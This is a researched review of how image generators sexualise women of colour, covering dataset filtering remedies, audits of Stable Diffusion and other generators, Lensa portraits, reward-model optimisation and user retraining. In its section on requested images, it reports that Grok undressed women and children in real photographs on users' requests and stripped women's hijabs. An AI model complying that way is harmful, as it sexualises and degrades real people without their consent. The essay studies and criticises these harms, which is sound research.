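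Outsiders often can't examine how the training data for commercial models was filtered. *Haste Makes Waste?* notes that developers of image generators usually don't disclose details of their training data. Stranisci and Hardmeier surveyed 55 technical reports on language models and found that later ones disclosed less about filtering. Early developers published their filters, and some released the data both before and after filtering. Later reports often contain only a sentence or two about removing harmful content, or don't mention it. The reports for GPT-4, Claude and DeepSeek-V3 were among those that described no such filter.

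Models also still produce a good deal of sexualised content after filtering. *Erasing 'Ugly' from the Internet* found sexualised content in 22% of 1,200 generated images, although the developers had trained the models to be "safe for work". Explicit-content detectors aren't designed to remove all sexualised pictures, many of which show clothed women and are common in advertising.

### Comparing the remedies

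Developers can remove explicit images, tag them, reweight what remains, add ordinary images or write new captions. The earlier invented example can show how these options compare. In it, pornographers named Latina women's ethnicity far more often than other publishers did, and a tenth of each group's images were explicit. Captions named the group in 800 explicit and 900 ordinary images of Latina women, and in 350 explicit and 3,150 ordinary images of white women.

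Suppose a filter removes 90% of explicit images and 5% of ordinary ones in each group. In the row for new captions, software correctly names every woman's race.

| Remedy | Entries naming Latina women | Explicit share, Latina women | Explicit share, white women | Relative rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing, or tags that nobody uses | 1,700 | 47% | 10% | 4.7 |
| Removal | 935 | 8.6% | 1.2% | 7.4 |
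| Removal and reweighting | 935, counted as 1,700 | 8.6% | 1.2% | 7.4 |
| Removal and 6,000 more ordinary images of Latina women | 6,935 | 1.2% | 1.2% | 1.0 |
| New captions | 10,000 | 10% | 10% | 1.0 |
| Removal and new captions | 8,650 | 1.2% | 1.2% | 1.0 |

Removal has the largest effect on the absolute rate. After filtering, about one in twelve entries that name Latina women would contain an explicit image, compared with almost one in two before. Yet the relative rate would rise from 4.7 to 7.4, so an auditor who reported only relative rates would conclude that the filter had done harm. The relative rate rises even though the filter treats both groups identically. The filter divides both groups' odds by the same number, so the ratio between the odds stays at 8, and the relative rate approaches that ratio as explicit images become rare.

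Removal also eliminates 45% of the entries that name Latina women, compared with 14% of those that name white women. Real detectors would change these figures in ways that are hard to predict. Leu and colleagues found fewer false alarms for darker skin, so fewer ordinary pictures of some women of colour would be wrongly removed, but nobody has measured whether the same detectors miss explicit pictures of these women more often.

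Hong and colleagues suggest removing every image from websites that Cloudflare classes as unsafe, about 1% of CommonPool. This rule doesn't depend on what the woman in the picture looks like, so her face or skin can't cause an error, but it would miss explicit images on general-purpose sites. They also consider removing all people from a dataset, which would stop a model from learning to sexualise anybody but would also leave it unable to draw people, such as nurses.

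Removal is the only remedy on this list that helps the women in the pictures, many of whom never agreed to appear in a dataset. Abuse images have to be removed regardless of how that affects the balance between groups.

Tagging explicit content instead of deleting it preserves the evidence. Auditors could not have studied this content in LAION-400M if its builders had deleted it all and published nothing about it. But tags protect people only if users act on them, and they fail more often for some groups if the detector does. A better compromise would be to remove the images and publish how many were removed for each identity word.

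**Reweighting** makes up for the images a filter removes by giving more weight to those that remain. In the table it leaves the explicit share at 8.6%, because the remaining explicit images gain weight along with the ordinary ones. A developer could instead give extra weight only to pictures that a person or a good detector has confirmed as ordinary. Reweighting has limits for small groups because it works like repeating images, and OpenAI found that DALL·E 2's predecessors copied training images that had many near-duplicates. If a few hundred pictures represent all South Asian women, a model may learn those particular faces.

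Adding ordinary images addresses a shortage directly, and it is the only remedy that gives a model more to learn from about what women of colour do. In the example, lowering the rate for Latina women to the rate for white women takes 6,000 extra pictures, more than six times the number of captioned ordinary pictures left after filtering. The extra pictures could come from licensed photographs and local news archives. Generated images cost less, and MONET includes almost 14 million of them, but if the model that generates them already sexualises women, its pictures of women could bring the same bias back.

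**New captions** have become common because detailed descriptions improve image generators. Aubin and colleagues used four models to caption every picture in MONET so that one model's captioning patterns wouldn't spread through the whole dataset. Recaptioning breaks the link between racial words and pornography if that link comes mainly from how publishers label pictures, but it doesn't remove a real difference in the pictures themselves. If 20% of images of Latina women and 10% of images of white women were explicit, accurate captions would still leave a relative rate of 2.

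Captioning models also make mistakes. A model that avoids mentioning race would remove the word "Latina" from pornographic captions, but also from the caption of a picture of a Latina nurse. A model that avoids mentioning nudity would be worse, because a generator trained on its captions would learn to produce explicit pictures from innocent prompts. It is therefore safest to write new captions after removing most of the explicit pictures.

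In the example, removal followed by new captions gives the best result for the least effort, but only because the example assumes that explicit images are equally common in both groups and that the software makes no mistakes about race. If either assumption is wrong, the developer would also have to add ordinary images, and somebody would first have to measure the four pass rates to work out how many.

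## Audits of generated images and reports from users

An image generator such as Stable Diffusion turns a written prompt into a picture. If its training data link a group's name to explicit images, an ordinary prompt that names the group may produce a sexualised picture. Auditors look for this by comparing the pictures generated from prompts that differ only in the group they name. When someone asks a chatbot to undress a woman in a photograph, the sexual intent comes from the user, so such cases are evidence about users and safeguards, not about whether a model sexualises people without being asked.

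### Women from different countries

Ghosh and Caliskan (2023) ran the first detailed test in *'Person' == Light-skinned, Western Man, and Sexualization of Women of Color*. They wrote 136 prompts for Stable Diffusion 2.1, all based on "a front-facing photo of a person". Some replaced "person" with "man", "woman" or "person of nonbinary gender", and most added a continent or one of 27 countries, as in "a front-facing photo of a woman from Peru". They generated 50 images per prompt, or 6,800 in total, using random settings like those an ordinary user would get, and never reran a prompt.

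The researchers wanted to know what kind of person Stable Diffusion produces by default. They found the sexualised images by accident, Ghosh told the University of Washington (2023). The model's safety checker replaces images it classes as explicit with black squares, and prompts for women from Latin America and Egypt produced enough of these squares to make the researchers look more closely.

They then scored the images with a five-class detector like the one Leu and colleagues tested, and counted an image as explicit if it scored higher for "sexy" than for "neutral". They report average scores for 11 countries in a table and for a few other prompts in the text, but not how many images met this rule.

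| Women from | Average "sexy" score | Average "neutral" score |
|---|---|---|
| Venezuela | 0.77 | 0.29 |
| Colombia | 0.73 | 0.51 |
| Peru | 0.63 | 0.51 |
| Mexico | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| India | 0.39 | 0.77 |
| United States | 0.32 | 0.69 |
| Egypt | 0.28 | 0.64 |
| Australia | 0.23 | 0.71 |
| United Kingdom | 0.16 | 0.89 |
| Ethiopia | 0.14 | 0.91 |
| Japan | 0.13 | 0.90 |

(The paper's text gives 0.11 for the United Kingdom.) Prompts for "woman" averaged 0.26 and prompts for "man" 0.04.

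In the table, only Venezuela, Colombia, Peru and Mexico have an average "sexy" score higher than their "neutral" score. Ghosh and Caliskan also list Indian and Egyptian women among those the model sexualises, but India's score is only slightly above that of the United States, and Egypt's is below it. Japanese and Ethiopian women scored lower than British women. The scores are good evidence that the model sexualises women from some Latin American countries, but they do not support the broader claim about women of colour in the paper's title.

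The gap of 0.45 between Venezuela and the United States is too large to be due to chance. With 50 images per prompt, chance would seldom produce a gap of more than about 0.19 between two of these averages, even if the individual scores varied as much as possible. The gap of 0.07 between India and the United States could easily be due to chance. But when the researchers looked at the images themselves, they found that those of American and European women were mostly headshots, while those of Latin American, Indian and Egyptian women drew attention to the breasts and hips. They do not say how many images fitted this description.

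Ghosh and Caliskan describe the scores as the probabilities that an image belongs to each of the five classes, so the "sexy" and "neutral" averages should add up to no more than 1. For Colombia they add up to 1.24, and eight of the 11 rows exceed 1 by more than rounding could explain. Venezuela's score of 0.77 therefore doesn't mean that 77% of the pictures of Venezuelan women were sexualised. The high ranking of the Latin American countries is more trustworthy than the exact numbers, because the blacked-out images and the researchers' own inspection support it. The safety checker blacked out 17 of the 150 images for Venezuela, Colombia and Peru, presumably among the most explicit, so the detector never scored them.

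Ghosh and Caliskan defend their detector by citing earlier research in which it missed images that people considered explicit, so their scores are more likely to be too low than too high. The detector's errors could still differ between countries.

None of the prompts contained "Latina" or "Desi", which had high explicit rates in LAION-400M, so the audit did not test the words for which the evidence in the data is strongest. The researchers named places because a phrase such as "Asian person" could refer to either ethnicity or continent, which was a reasonable choice for their original question.

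In an informal check, Ghosh and Caliskan repeated the worst prompts with Safe Latent Diffusion, a version of the model that suppresses explicit content. "Sexy" scores fell from 0.6 to 0.8 to between 0.4 and 0.5, still higher than the scores for images of American women generated without suppression.

### Black and white girls in four generators

Psychologists use "adultification" for the tendency to see Black girls as older, more sexual and more to blame for their actions than white girls of the same age. Castleman and Korolova (2025), in *Adultification Bias in LLMs and Text-to-Image Models*, tested AI models for a similar bias. They used four image generators: Meta's, Playground v2.5, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large and FLUX.1-dev. From each they requested 360 pictures of Black and white girls aged 10, 14 and 18 in a dress, using three adjectives for the girls' appearance.

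The researchers found that automatic methods described the pictures poorly, so they recruited 192 people in the United States, balanced by race and gender. For each picture, six of them estimated the girl's age and rated how revealing her clothes were on a scale from 1 to 5. The table shows the average for Black girls minus the average for white girls.

| Generator | Clothing score, range over the three ages | Estimated age, when the prompt said 18 |
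|---|---|---|
| Playground v2.5 | +0.51 to +0.77 | +3.5 years |
| Meta | +0.20 to +0.27 | +2.2 years |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | +0.04 to +0.12 | +2.5 years |
| FLUX.1-dev | −0.16 to +0.17 | −0.5 years |

Playground put Black girls in more revealing clothes than white girls at all three ages, and each difference was statistically significant. Meta's generator showed a smaller gap, significant at the 5% level only for the youngest age. Stable Diffusion and FLUX showed no significant gap in clothing. Stable Diffusion made Black girls look older than white girls when the prompt said 18, but 1.2 years younger when it said 10.

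The raters may themselves adultify Black girls, but that alone could not explain these results, because the same kind of raters found large gaps for one generator and none for another.

A generator with a small gap between Black and white girls is not necessarily safer. For the two older ages, Stable Diffusion and FLUX showed both groups in more revealing clothes than Meta's generator and Playground did. A developer who reported only the gap could close it by making the pictures of white girls worse.

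The published averages combine all three adjectives, one of which was sexual, so they mix how the generators responded to a sexual request with what they did without one. Castleman and Korolova left out images of Latina and Asian girls to save the cost of more ratings.

They did include both groups in their tests of language models. In one test, a model invented profiles for two girls whose names suggested their race and chose which of them should be tested for sexually transmitted infections. GPT-4o chose Black girls 20 percentage points more often than the white girls they were paired with. It chose Latina girls 10 points more often and Asian girls 14 points less often. GPT-3.5 Turbo showed a significant gap only for Latina girls, and two Llama models from Meta showed none for Black or Latina girls. As with the Stable Diffusion scores, grouping these results under "women of colour" would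 be misleading, because they go in opposite directions for different groups.

### Prompts about appearance

*Erasing 'Ugly' from the Internet* found sexualised content in 22% of 1,200 images generated from prompts that did not mention race. The researchers asked Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large and Freepik's F-Lite for images of men, women and non-binary people with particular features, such as "a woman with narrow lips". Sixty women and non-binary people living in the United Kingdom rated the images on several scales, including skin tone and sexualisation.

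Of the images, 86.5% fell in the lighter half of the skin-tone scale, leaving about 160 images of darker-skinned people of all genders. If 22% of those were sexualised too, there would be only about 36 to study. The researchers had skin-tone and sexualisation ratings for every image and could have compared them, but they broke down sexualisation only by gender and by whether the prompt was flattering, unflattering or neutral. Their study shows that darker-skinned people seldom appear by default, but not whether the generators sexualise them more when they do.

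Even the result for gender is uncertain. The researchers conclude that neutral prompts for women produced less sexualised pictures than several other kinds of prompt. But they appear to have reversed the differences calculated by *statsmodels*, a statistics package that subtracts the first group's average from the second's. If so, neutral prompts for women produced more sexualised pictures than those other prompts. Correcting the error would also remove the paper's odd finding that flattering descriptions of women led to exaggeratedly ugly faces.

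Of these studies, the one by Doh and colleagues has the best design for comparing races. They used the prompt "Front photo of a" followed by an attribute, a race and a gender, as in "Front photo of a trustworthy Black woman". They tested ten attributes, such as "happy" and "unintelligent", and a neutral version without one. They generated 200 images for each combination, so Stable Diffusion 2.1 and Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium each produced 2,200 images of Asian women, 2,200 of Black women and 2,200 of white women. That is enough to measure each racial group's flag rate to within about two percentage points.

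They ran an explicit-content detector on all of these images and published its flag rates by attribute and race as a heatmap. Their written analysis covers only the difference between women and men, and they draw no conclusion about whether the detector flagged Asian or Black women more often than white women. Both models showed women with more bare skin at the neck, shoulders and chest than men, whatever the attribute.

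Doh and colleagues do analyse race for a related measure. They measured how much more closely pictures of "attractive" people resembled pictures made with positive attributes than pictures made with negative ones. In Stable Diffusion 2.1, this link between looks and character was much stronger for Asian women (0.084) and Black women (0.053) than for white women (0.013). In version 3.5 the values were nearly equal, at 0.052, 0.061 and 0.051. The measure covers attractiveness rather than sexualisation, but the change is a reason not to assume that racial differences found in the older model persist in the newer one.

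Prompts for "Asian" people produced only faces that looked Chinese, Korean or Japanese. The study therefore provides no evidence of how these generators show Indian, Pakistani or Indonesian women.

### How far the audits disagree

The studies hardly overlap, so their findings conflict less than they seem to. The strongest result, from 2023, is about women from Latin American countries, and none of the three newer studies included prompts for Latin American women. Castleman and Korolova found no gap in clothing between Black and white girls in Stable Diffusion 3.5, but Ghosh and Caliskan had not found high scores for Ethiopian women in version 2.1 either. None of these studies repeated the prompts for Venezuela or Colombia with a newer model, which would be the most obvious follow-up and an inexpensive one.

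The results differ most clearly between generators. Playground and FLUX received the same prompts and were judged in the same way, but only Playground put Black girls in more revealing clothes. Whether image generators sexualise women of colour more than white women therefore depends on the model and the group.

All of these generators are also old by now. Castleman and Korolova finished their experiments in April 2025, and the January 2026 study used models that were already in circulation by then. *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (2026) covers two newer commercial generators, Gemini Flash 2.5 Image and GPT Image 1.5, but measures gender and skin tone. It cites Balestri's earlier finding that ChatGPT-4o moderated sexual content and content about women more strictly than violent content and content about men. Strict moderation protects users from unwanted images, but if a product blocks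 most sexualised images, an auditor can't easily tell whether the underlying model still produces them.

### What users saw

In December 2022, Melissa Heikkilä, a journalist of Asian heritage, tried Lensa, an app that used Stable Diffusion to turn selfies into stylised portraits. She reported in MIT Technology Review's *The Viral AI avatar App Lensa Undressed Me* (2022) that 16 of her 100 portraits were topless and another 14 showed her in very little clothing and sexualised poses. Many looked like generic Asian women from anime or video games rather than like her.

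Heikkilä also compared her results with those of colleagues. A white woman got far fewer sexualised portraits, with only a couple of nudes, while a woman of Chinese heritage got results much like Heikkilä's. Mia Mercado, a writer who is half white and half Filipina, had a similar but milder experience. Popular Science's *The good and the bad of Lensa’s AI portraits* quotes her article in The Cut, which describes most of her portraits as showing "an ambiguously Asian woman", often with a large chest.

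The experiences of four women can't establish how often this happens, and people who get striking results are more likely to write about them. Still, the comparison with a white colleague makes their accounts stronger evidence than a complaint about one person's portraits would be.

At first sight they contradict the low score for Japanese women in the 2023 audit. There are several possible explanations:

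- **An older model.** Lensa apparently used the first version of Stable Diffusion, while Ghosh and Caliskan tested version 2.1.
- **No safety filter.** A spokesperson for Stability AI, which develops Stable Diffusion, said the original model came with a filter that would have removed such images, and that Lensa did not appear to have used it.
- **The app's own choices.** Users supplied selfies and a gender, and the app's developers chose the styles and settings.

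When Heikkilä told Lensa that she was a man, she got more realistic portraits, several in a white coat like a doctor's or chef's, although some sexualised female images still appeared. Prisma Labs, the company behind Lensa, said that "sporadic sexualization" happened to people of all genders and blamed the unfiltered web data used to train Stable Diffusion, the app's underlying model. But the same model could produce clothed portraits of the same woman, so the company had some control over the result, which matters for deciding who is responsible.

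Ghosh, Lutz and Caliskan (2024) interviewed 14 people for *I don't see myself represented here at all* and showed each of them 50 Stable Diffusion 2.1 images per prompt. The prompts usually matched the participant's own gender and nationality. Three women, from Mexico, Egypt and Venezuela, noticed black squares among the images and asked what they were. The interviewers explained that the software had censored those images as explicit.

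The Venezuelan, Mexican and Egyptian participants were all angry. For "woman from Venezuela", eight of the 50 images were black squares, and the Venezuelan participant was too angry to talk for the first few minutes of her task. She said that some of the women in the other images wore no clothes or looked flirtatious, and that women in Venezuela do not go about like that. The Mexican participant had only one black square for "woman from Mexico" but considered several of the visible images sexualised. The Egyptian participant asked why this happened only for certain prompts.

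Eight black squares in 50 images is a rate of 16%, well above the false-alarm rates that Leu and colleagues measured for this kind of safety checker on ordinary photographs of women, although any single black square could be a false alarm.

Women from other countries had different complaints. The Chinese participant objected to pictures of people in face masks, and the Pakistani participant objected that nearly all the pictures showed rural people. The Bangladeshi participant, who belongs to an Indigenous community, found nobody in the pictures who looked like her. These differences fit the uneven pattern in the 2023 scores, although one woman cannot represent a country and the researchers do not claim that she does. The interviews add evidence that the images upset the women they are supposed to represent, but they used the same model and prompts as the 2023 audit, so they are not a separate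 test of how often sexualised images occur.

### Images that users asked for

In late December 2025, users of the social network X began asking its chatbot, Grok, to undress women and children in real photographs, put them in bikinis or place them in sexual poses. *Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images* (Fatimah, 2026) quotes a post from Grok's account about "lapses in safeguards". *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) reports that Grok created and publicly shared at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women. The figure is based on separate estimates by the New York Times and the Center for Countering Digital Hate.

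Tenbarge's *Grok Is Being Used to Mock and Strip Women in Hijabs* describes WIRED's review of 500 images that Grok produced between 6 and 9 January 2026. In around 5% of them, Grok had followed a request to take religious or cultural clothing off a woman or put it on her. Saris and modest Islamic clothing were the most common, but the images also included nuns' habits and Japanese school uniforms.

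In one case, a user with more than 180,000 followers told Grok to remove the hijabs from three women in a photograph and dress them in revealing party clothes. Grok generated the image, which received more than 700,000 views. The Council on American-Islamic Relations, a Muslim civil rights group, called on Elon Musk, whose company owns Grok, to stop people from using Grok this way.

Many such images are not explicit. A picture of a woman with her hair uncovered would be harmless if she had chosen it, but in these images a stranger has overruled her decision to cover her hair. Mary Anne Franks, a law professor who heads the Cyber Civil Rights Initiative, told Tenbarge that this kind of control may fall outside the criminal definitions of image-based sexual abuse. An explicit-content detector would also miss many of these images.

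The 5% is based on clothing rather than ethnicity, so it does not measure the share of Grok's victims who were women of colour. It would exclude a South Asian woman in jeans and include a white woman whom somebody had put in a sari. Noelle Martin, a lawyer who researches deepfake abuse, said in the same article that such abuse has disproportionately affected women of colour. She may well be right, but the article gives no rates for women of colour and white women to compare.

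A higher rate for women of colour might only reflect whom users chose to target. A researcher could test whether a model makes the abuse worse for some groups by submitting the same request with generated photographs of adults from each group and comparing how often the model refuses.

Of the four generators Castleman and Korolova tested, only Meta's refused any requests. It refused sexualised requests about Black girls less often than those about white or Asian girls, but they made too few attempts for the difference to be statistically significant. If a larger test confirmed the difference, Black girls would have less protection from the same abusive request, even if the generator treated every group alike in response to non-sexual requests.

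## Tracing sexualised images to training data and later training

LAION's datasets often pair "Latina" with explicit images, and some generators trained on LAION data sexualise Latin American women. The training data are the obvious explanation, and testing it would require changing only the data and checking whether the generated images change. No published study appears to have done this for women of colour, although several have done part of it. These studies also suggest other possible causes, because developers and users continue to modify generators after their initial training.

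### Stable Diffusion before and after filtering

In 2023 the Washington Post searched for "Latina" in Stable Diffusion's early training data and found a pornographic term in 20% of the captions or web addresses. More than 30% of the images had scores that marked them as almost certainly unsafe. The Post also found that version 2.1 of the generator, whose developers had excluded images marked unsafe, produced more innocuous pictures of Latinas than version 1.5.

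The two percentages imply that at least a tenth of the "Latina" entries had a high unsafe score but no pornographic term, so a filter that checked only words would have missed them. The percentages are also further evidence that explicit material often accompanies "Latina", and they come from newer data than the LAION-400M captions that Birhane and colleagues counted. But they cover only that word, so they don't show whether explicit material accompanies it disproportionately often.

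The change between versions is what one would expect if explicit images had caused the sexualised pictures. It is weak evidence of cause, however, because the developers changed much more than the filter. Willison, in *Stable Diffusion 2.0 and the Importance of Negative Prompts for Good Results*, calls version 2.0 "a very different model". Three other changes could have affected the pictures:

- **The text encoder.** This network turns the prompt into the numbers that guide the picture. Version 1.5 used OpenAI's CLIP, and version 2 uses OpenCLIP, which LAION developed. The word "Latina" therefore reaches the image network as different numbers.
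- **The number of people.** According to Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion v2.1 and DreamStudio Updates 7-Dec 22* (2022), the filter for version 2.0 "dramatically cut down on the number of people in the dataset".
- **The rest of the training.** Hugging Face's *Stable Diffusion v2-base Model Card* describes a model that its developers trained from scratch, using only images with an aesthetic score of at least 4.5. Version 2.1 then received more data and more training.

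The new encoder could have made the pictures less sexualised even without a filter, but it could also have weakened the filter's effect. If LAION trained the encoder on explicit image-text pairs, the encoder may still link "Latina" to sexual words, even though the image network was not trained on those pictures.

Version 2.1 also had a looser filter than its predecessor. According to Microsoft's copy of the model's documentation, *stabilityai-stable-diffusion-2-1*, the developers first trained on images with an unsafe score of up to 0.1, then raised the limit to 0.98 for the last 155,000 steps, about 8% of the total. Stability AI explains that users had complained about the pictures of people, and that the new setting reduced false alarms. The higher limit would also have let in many pictures that are sexualised but not pornographic, such as lingerie advertisements.

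This may be why Ghosh and Caliskan still found that version 2.1 sexualised women from some Latin American countries. Their result is consistent with the Post's because they compared nationalities within one version, while the Post compared two versions for one group. A filter can make pictures of every group less sexual but still leave a large gap between groups.

Results for Japan also differ between early and later versions of Stable Diffusion. *Safe Latent Diffusion* (2022) prompted an early version with the names of 50 countries, each followed by "body", generated 100 images for each, and counted exposed genitals with the detector NudeNet. "Japanese" and "Asian" produced significantly more nudity than any other ethnic or geographic term. In Ghosh and Caliskan's test of version 2.1, Japanese women had the lowest "sexy" score of the 11 nationalities in the table.

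The stricter filtering could explain this reversal, but so could the two teams' different prompts and detectors. "Japanese body" may produce nude images even if "a front-facing photo of a woman from Japan" does not. Running both prompts on both versions would take little work and could separate these explanations.

### Sexual objectification in CLIP

A text encoder can carry associations of its own, so what CLIP models learn about women matters. In *Contrastive Language-Vision AI Models Pretrained on Web-Scraped Multimodal Data Exhibit Sexual Objectification*, Wolfe, Yang and colleagues (2022) tested nine CLIP models, eight from OpenAI and one trained on LAION-400M. Psychologists use "sexual objectification" to mean treating a person as a body or a collection of body parts while disregarding human characteristics such as emotions.

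The first experiment used photographs of ten women from a psychology database. Each woman posed with angry, sad, happy and neutral expressions, once in a black shirt and once in a black bra. The researchers measured how much closer each photograph lay to descriptions such as "angry woman" than to the same descriptions without the emotion. If *s*(*w*) is that difference in cosine similarity for photograph *w*, the effect size is

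$$d=\frac{\text{mean of } s \text{ over } X-\text{mean of } s \text{ over } Y}{\text{standard deviation of } s \text{ over all photographs}}$$

where *X* is the set of fully clothed photographs and *Y* the set of partially clothed ones. Suppose the word "angry" raises the similarity by 0.03 for the clothed women and by 0.01 for the others, with a standard deviation of 0.02. Then *d* is 1.0. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.8 a large one.

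Seven of the nine models associated strongly expressed anger significantly more with the clothed women, with effects of up to 1.37. Five did so for sadness, with effects of up to 1.61. Results for happiness were inconsistent. The same women showed the same emotions in both sets, so clothing is the most likely explanation for the difference. Web publishers probably caption a photograph of a woman in a bra with words about underwear rather than her mood. A model trained on such captions would give the same result without having learned to represent the women as less human.

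The difference also appeared in a captioning program that uses CLIP. Wolfe and colleagues had the program write 1,000 captions for each photograph, and words for the intended emotion were used less than half as often for the partially clothed women.

Another experiment used ordinary photographs of female and male scientists, doctors and chief executives from Google Images, and compared each picture's similarity to sexual descriptions, such as "person to kiss", with its similarity to words for the profession. Relative to the profession words, women's pictures were significantly closer than men's to the sexual descriptions in eight models for business, seven for medicine and three for science. A model would also produce this gap if it matched women less well to words like "surgeon" but linked neither sex to sexual descriptions.

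The researchers then tested two image generators, Stable Diffusion 1.4 and VQGAN-CLIP, with prompts that gave only an age, from 12 to 18, and "girl" or "boy". VQGAN-CLIP repeatedly adjusts an image to raise the score that CLIP gives it for the prompt. A five-class detector classified up to 73% of VQGAN-CLIP's images of girls as sexualised, and up to 42% of Stable Diffusion's. For boys, the rate never exceeded 9%.

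For ethical reasons, the researchers looked only at images from the prompts for age 18. Two of them rated VQGAN-CLIP's images without knowing the detector's results:

| Judged as sexualised | First rater | Second rater | Detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images of girls | 75% | 88% | 47% |
| Images of boys | 9% | 12% | 3% |

For both sexes, the detector classed fewer images as sexualised than either human rater did, so false positives for women do not explain the gap.

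Two of the paper's nine models share the same basic design but were trained on different datasets. The one trained on LAION-400M had larger effects than OpenAI's in all six tests of emotion (three emotions, each strongly and weakly expressed), while the differences in the tests of professions were mixed. This is consistent with the training data having an influence, but two models are too few to establish that. The emotion result also doesn't carry over directly to Stable Diffusion, because version 1.4 takes its text encoder from OpenAI's ViT-L/14, one of the two models that showed no significant effect for either anger or sadness.

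All ten women in the database are white. The prompts for girls and boys did not mention race, and the researchers do not report the race of the professionals. Wolfe and colleagues found that CLIP-based systems sexualise women in general, including white women. They expect racialised sexualisation to be stronger, but present this as a hypothesis. A study that tested only Latina or Black women could mistake the general sexualisation of women for a racial pattern.

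### Datasets compared across many models

Ghate, Slaughter and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsic Bias is Predicted by Pretraining Data and Correlates with Downstream Performance*, compared a much larger set of 131 CLIP models trained on 26 datasets. They used the same kind of effect size to measure how closely each model linked groups of people, such as women and men or white and Black Americans, with pleasant things. They then used a regression to predict the effect size from the dataset, its size, the network's design and the number of parameters. The choice of dataset was the strongest predictor, and the network's design had minimal influence.

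Datasets that developers had filtered to improve performance tended to produce more biased models, and filtering by a neural network led to more bias than filtering by simpler rules. One such dataset raised the predicted effect size by about 0.6 over the baseline.

These results make it more plausible that sexualisation also comes from the data, but pleasantness, like sentiment, is a poor measure of sexualisation. The comparison is also observational, because Ghate and colleagues studied models that other people had trained, and teams that chose different datasets may also have chosen different training settings. The same limit applies to Girrbach and colleagues' finding that bias in LAION-400M predicts 60 to 70% of the variation in models' gender bias.

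### Reward models

After initial training, developers often improve an image generator with a reward model, a program that scores how good a picture is. Some reward models learn to score pictures from people's choices between them. *Bias at the End of the Score* examines whether raising these scores also makes pictures more sexual.

The researchers used a method called ReNO, which leaves the generator unchanged and adjusts the random noise from which it makes a picture. In each step, the generator *G* turns the noise ε and the prompt *p* into a picture, and the reward model *R* scores it. The program works out which small change to the noise would raise the score, makes that change and starts again:

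$$\varepsilon_{t+1}=\varepsilon_t+\eta\,\nabla_{\varepsilon_t}\bigl[K(\varepsilon_t)+\lambda R(G(\varepsilon_t,p),p)\bigr]$$

Here η is the step size, λ is the weight of the reward, and *K* keeps the noise reasonably close to ordinary random noise. ∇ is the gradient, the direction in which the bracketed total rises fastest. After 100 steps, the researchers compared the resulting picture with the one generated from the original noise.

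The researchers ran prompts describing everyday scenes, such as a woman eating a pizza or a man riding a bike, on three fast image generators. PickScore, a reward model based on CLIP, had the largest effect. On average, it raised the share of pictures that a detector classed as explicit by 19 percentage points for female subjects and 7 for male ones. The proportion of bare skin also rose 2.3 times as much for women as for men. In some examples, the woman's clothes gradually disappeared as the score went up.

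The researchers counted every picture that the detector rated above "neutral", including those rated "low", so some of the 19 points may come from pictures that are suggestive rather than pornographic. The detector may also be biased against women. Leu and colleagues found such a bias in other detectors, although if a detector flagged the same extra share of women's pictures before and after optimisation, the bias would not affect the measured change.

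This experiment is stronger evidence of cause than the comparison between Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 2.1. Each pair of pictures used the same prompt, generator and starting noise, so raising the PickScore must have caused the change. A generator's pictures can therefore become more sexual with no change to its original training data.

The source of PickScore's preference is less clear. Its developers trained a CLIP model further on the choices of anonymous visitors to a website, who typed prompts and picked the picture they liked better. If visitors tended to prefer revealing pictures of women, PickScore would have learned to prefer them too. Optimising for plain CLIP produced a smaller rise, which supports this explanation. But the researchers also gave the two scores different weights, and CLIP's web data may have contributed to both rises.

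Neither the paper nor its appendix reports the rise in explicit content by race, although the study's design would have allowed it. The study used 420 prompts that combined one of six groups (Asian, Black, Indian, Latino, Middle Eastern or White) with one of two genders and one of 35 scenes, so it could have compared results for women of colour with those for white women.

The appendix does examine race in a different test, in which the reward models scored existing pictures of people against various descriptions. "Exotic" and "seductive" were among the words whose scores differed most between races. The researchers do not state which group scored higher for these words, so the result can't show which group the reward models sexualise.

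In a separate test with prompts that did not mention race, optimising images with two other reward models, HPS and ImageReward, turned most pictures of non-white people into pictures that a classifier labelled white (89% for HPS and 76% for ImageReward). If the same happened with prompts that named a race, some of the sexualised pictures counted for "Black woman" would show women who looked white. To analyse results by race, auditors would need to check the woman's perceived race both before and after optimisation.

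### Retraining by users

People who download an open image generator can retrain it on pictures they choose. Wagner and Cetinic (2025), in *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI*, studied CivitAI, the most active site for sharing these retrained models. They gave the ten most downloaded complete models the single-word prompts "woman" and "man", with the same settings and starting noise. In the resulting images, most of the women were nude, and many of the men wore professional clothes. The original Stable Diffusion models, from which most of the ten descend, also showed gender bias, but less of it.

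The retrained models thus added to an existing bias. Much of the added material had sexual captions. Most people who train small add-ons for these models use software to label the pictures, and the most common labelling programs take their vocabulary from an anime site with many explicit tags. Among the popular models whose training captions Wagner and Cetinic could read, about half had at least one sexual tag.

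The study does not analyse its results by race, but two of the add-ons on its list of the 30 most downloaded are for pictures of women and have the tag "asian". None has a tag for white women. This resembles the labelling on pornography sites, where uploaders mark departures from an unstated norm. The list shows demand for pictures of Asian women, but not that the add-ons sexualise them more than white women.

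User retraining also makes it harder to trace a picture to its source. *When Image Generation Goes Wrong* (2024) reports that several Stable Diffusion models produced explicit images mostly of White or Asian people from prompts that did not mention race. The researchers attribute this to the training data, and they make a similar claim about gender. The models always gave naked women female anatomy but also gave it to naked men in 12% of cases, which suggests that they had learned from many more pictures of naked women than of naked men.

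This is persuasive evidence of what the models had learned, but not of when they learned it. The pattern was clearest in Epic Realism and Dream Shaper, which are both retrained versions of Stable Diffusion, so the missing pictures of men could reflect LAION's data, the pictures that users added later, or both.

### The experiment that would settle the matter

A decisive test would train several copies of the same generator on slightly different data. For Latina and white women, the versions could be as follows:

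| Training data | What the comparison tests |
|---|---|
| Everything | How large the gap is to begin with |
| No explicit pairs of Latina or white women | Whether explicit pairs cause the gap |
| No explicit pairs of Latina women | Whether each group's own pairs matter most |
| No explicit pairs of white women | The same, for the comparison group |
| As many ordinary pairs missing as explicit ones | Whether any loss of pictures has the same effect |
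| All images, but no ethnic words in explicit captions | Whether the label matters more than the picture |

The researchers would replace every removed pair with a picture of something other than a person, so that all versions had the same amount of data. They would repeat the design for Black, East Asian and South Asian women. They would also have to train a new text encoder for each version, because an encoder that had learned from the explicit pairs could bring the association back.

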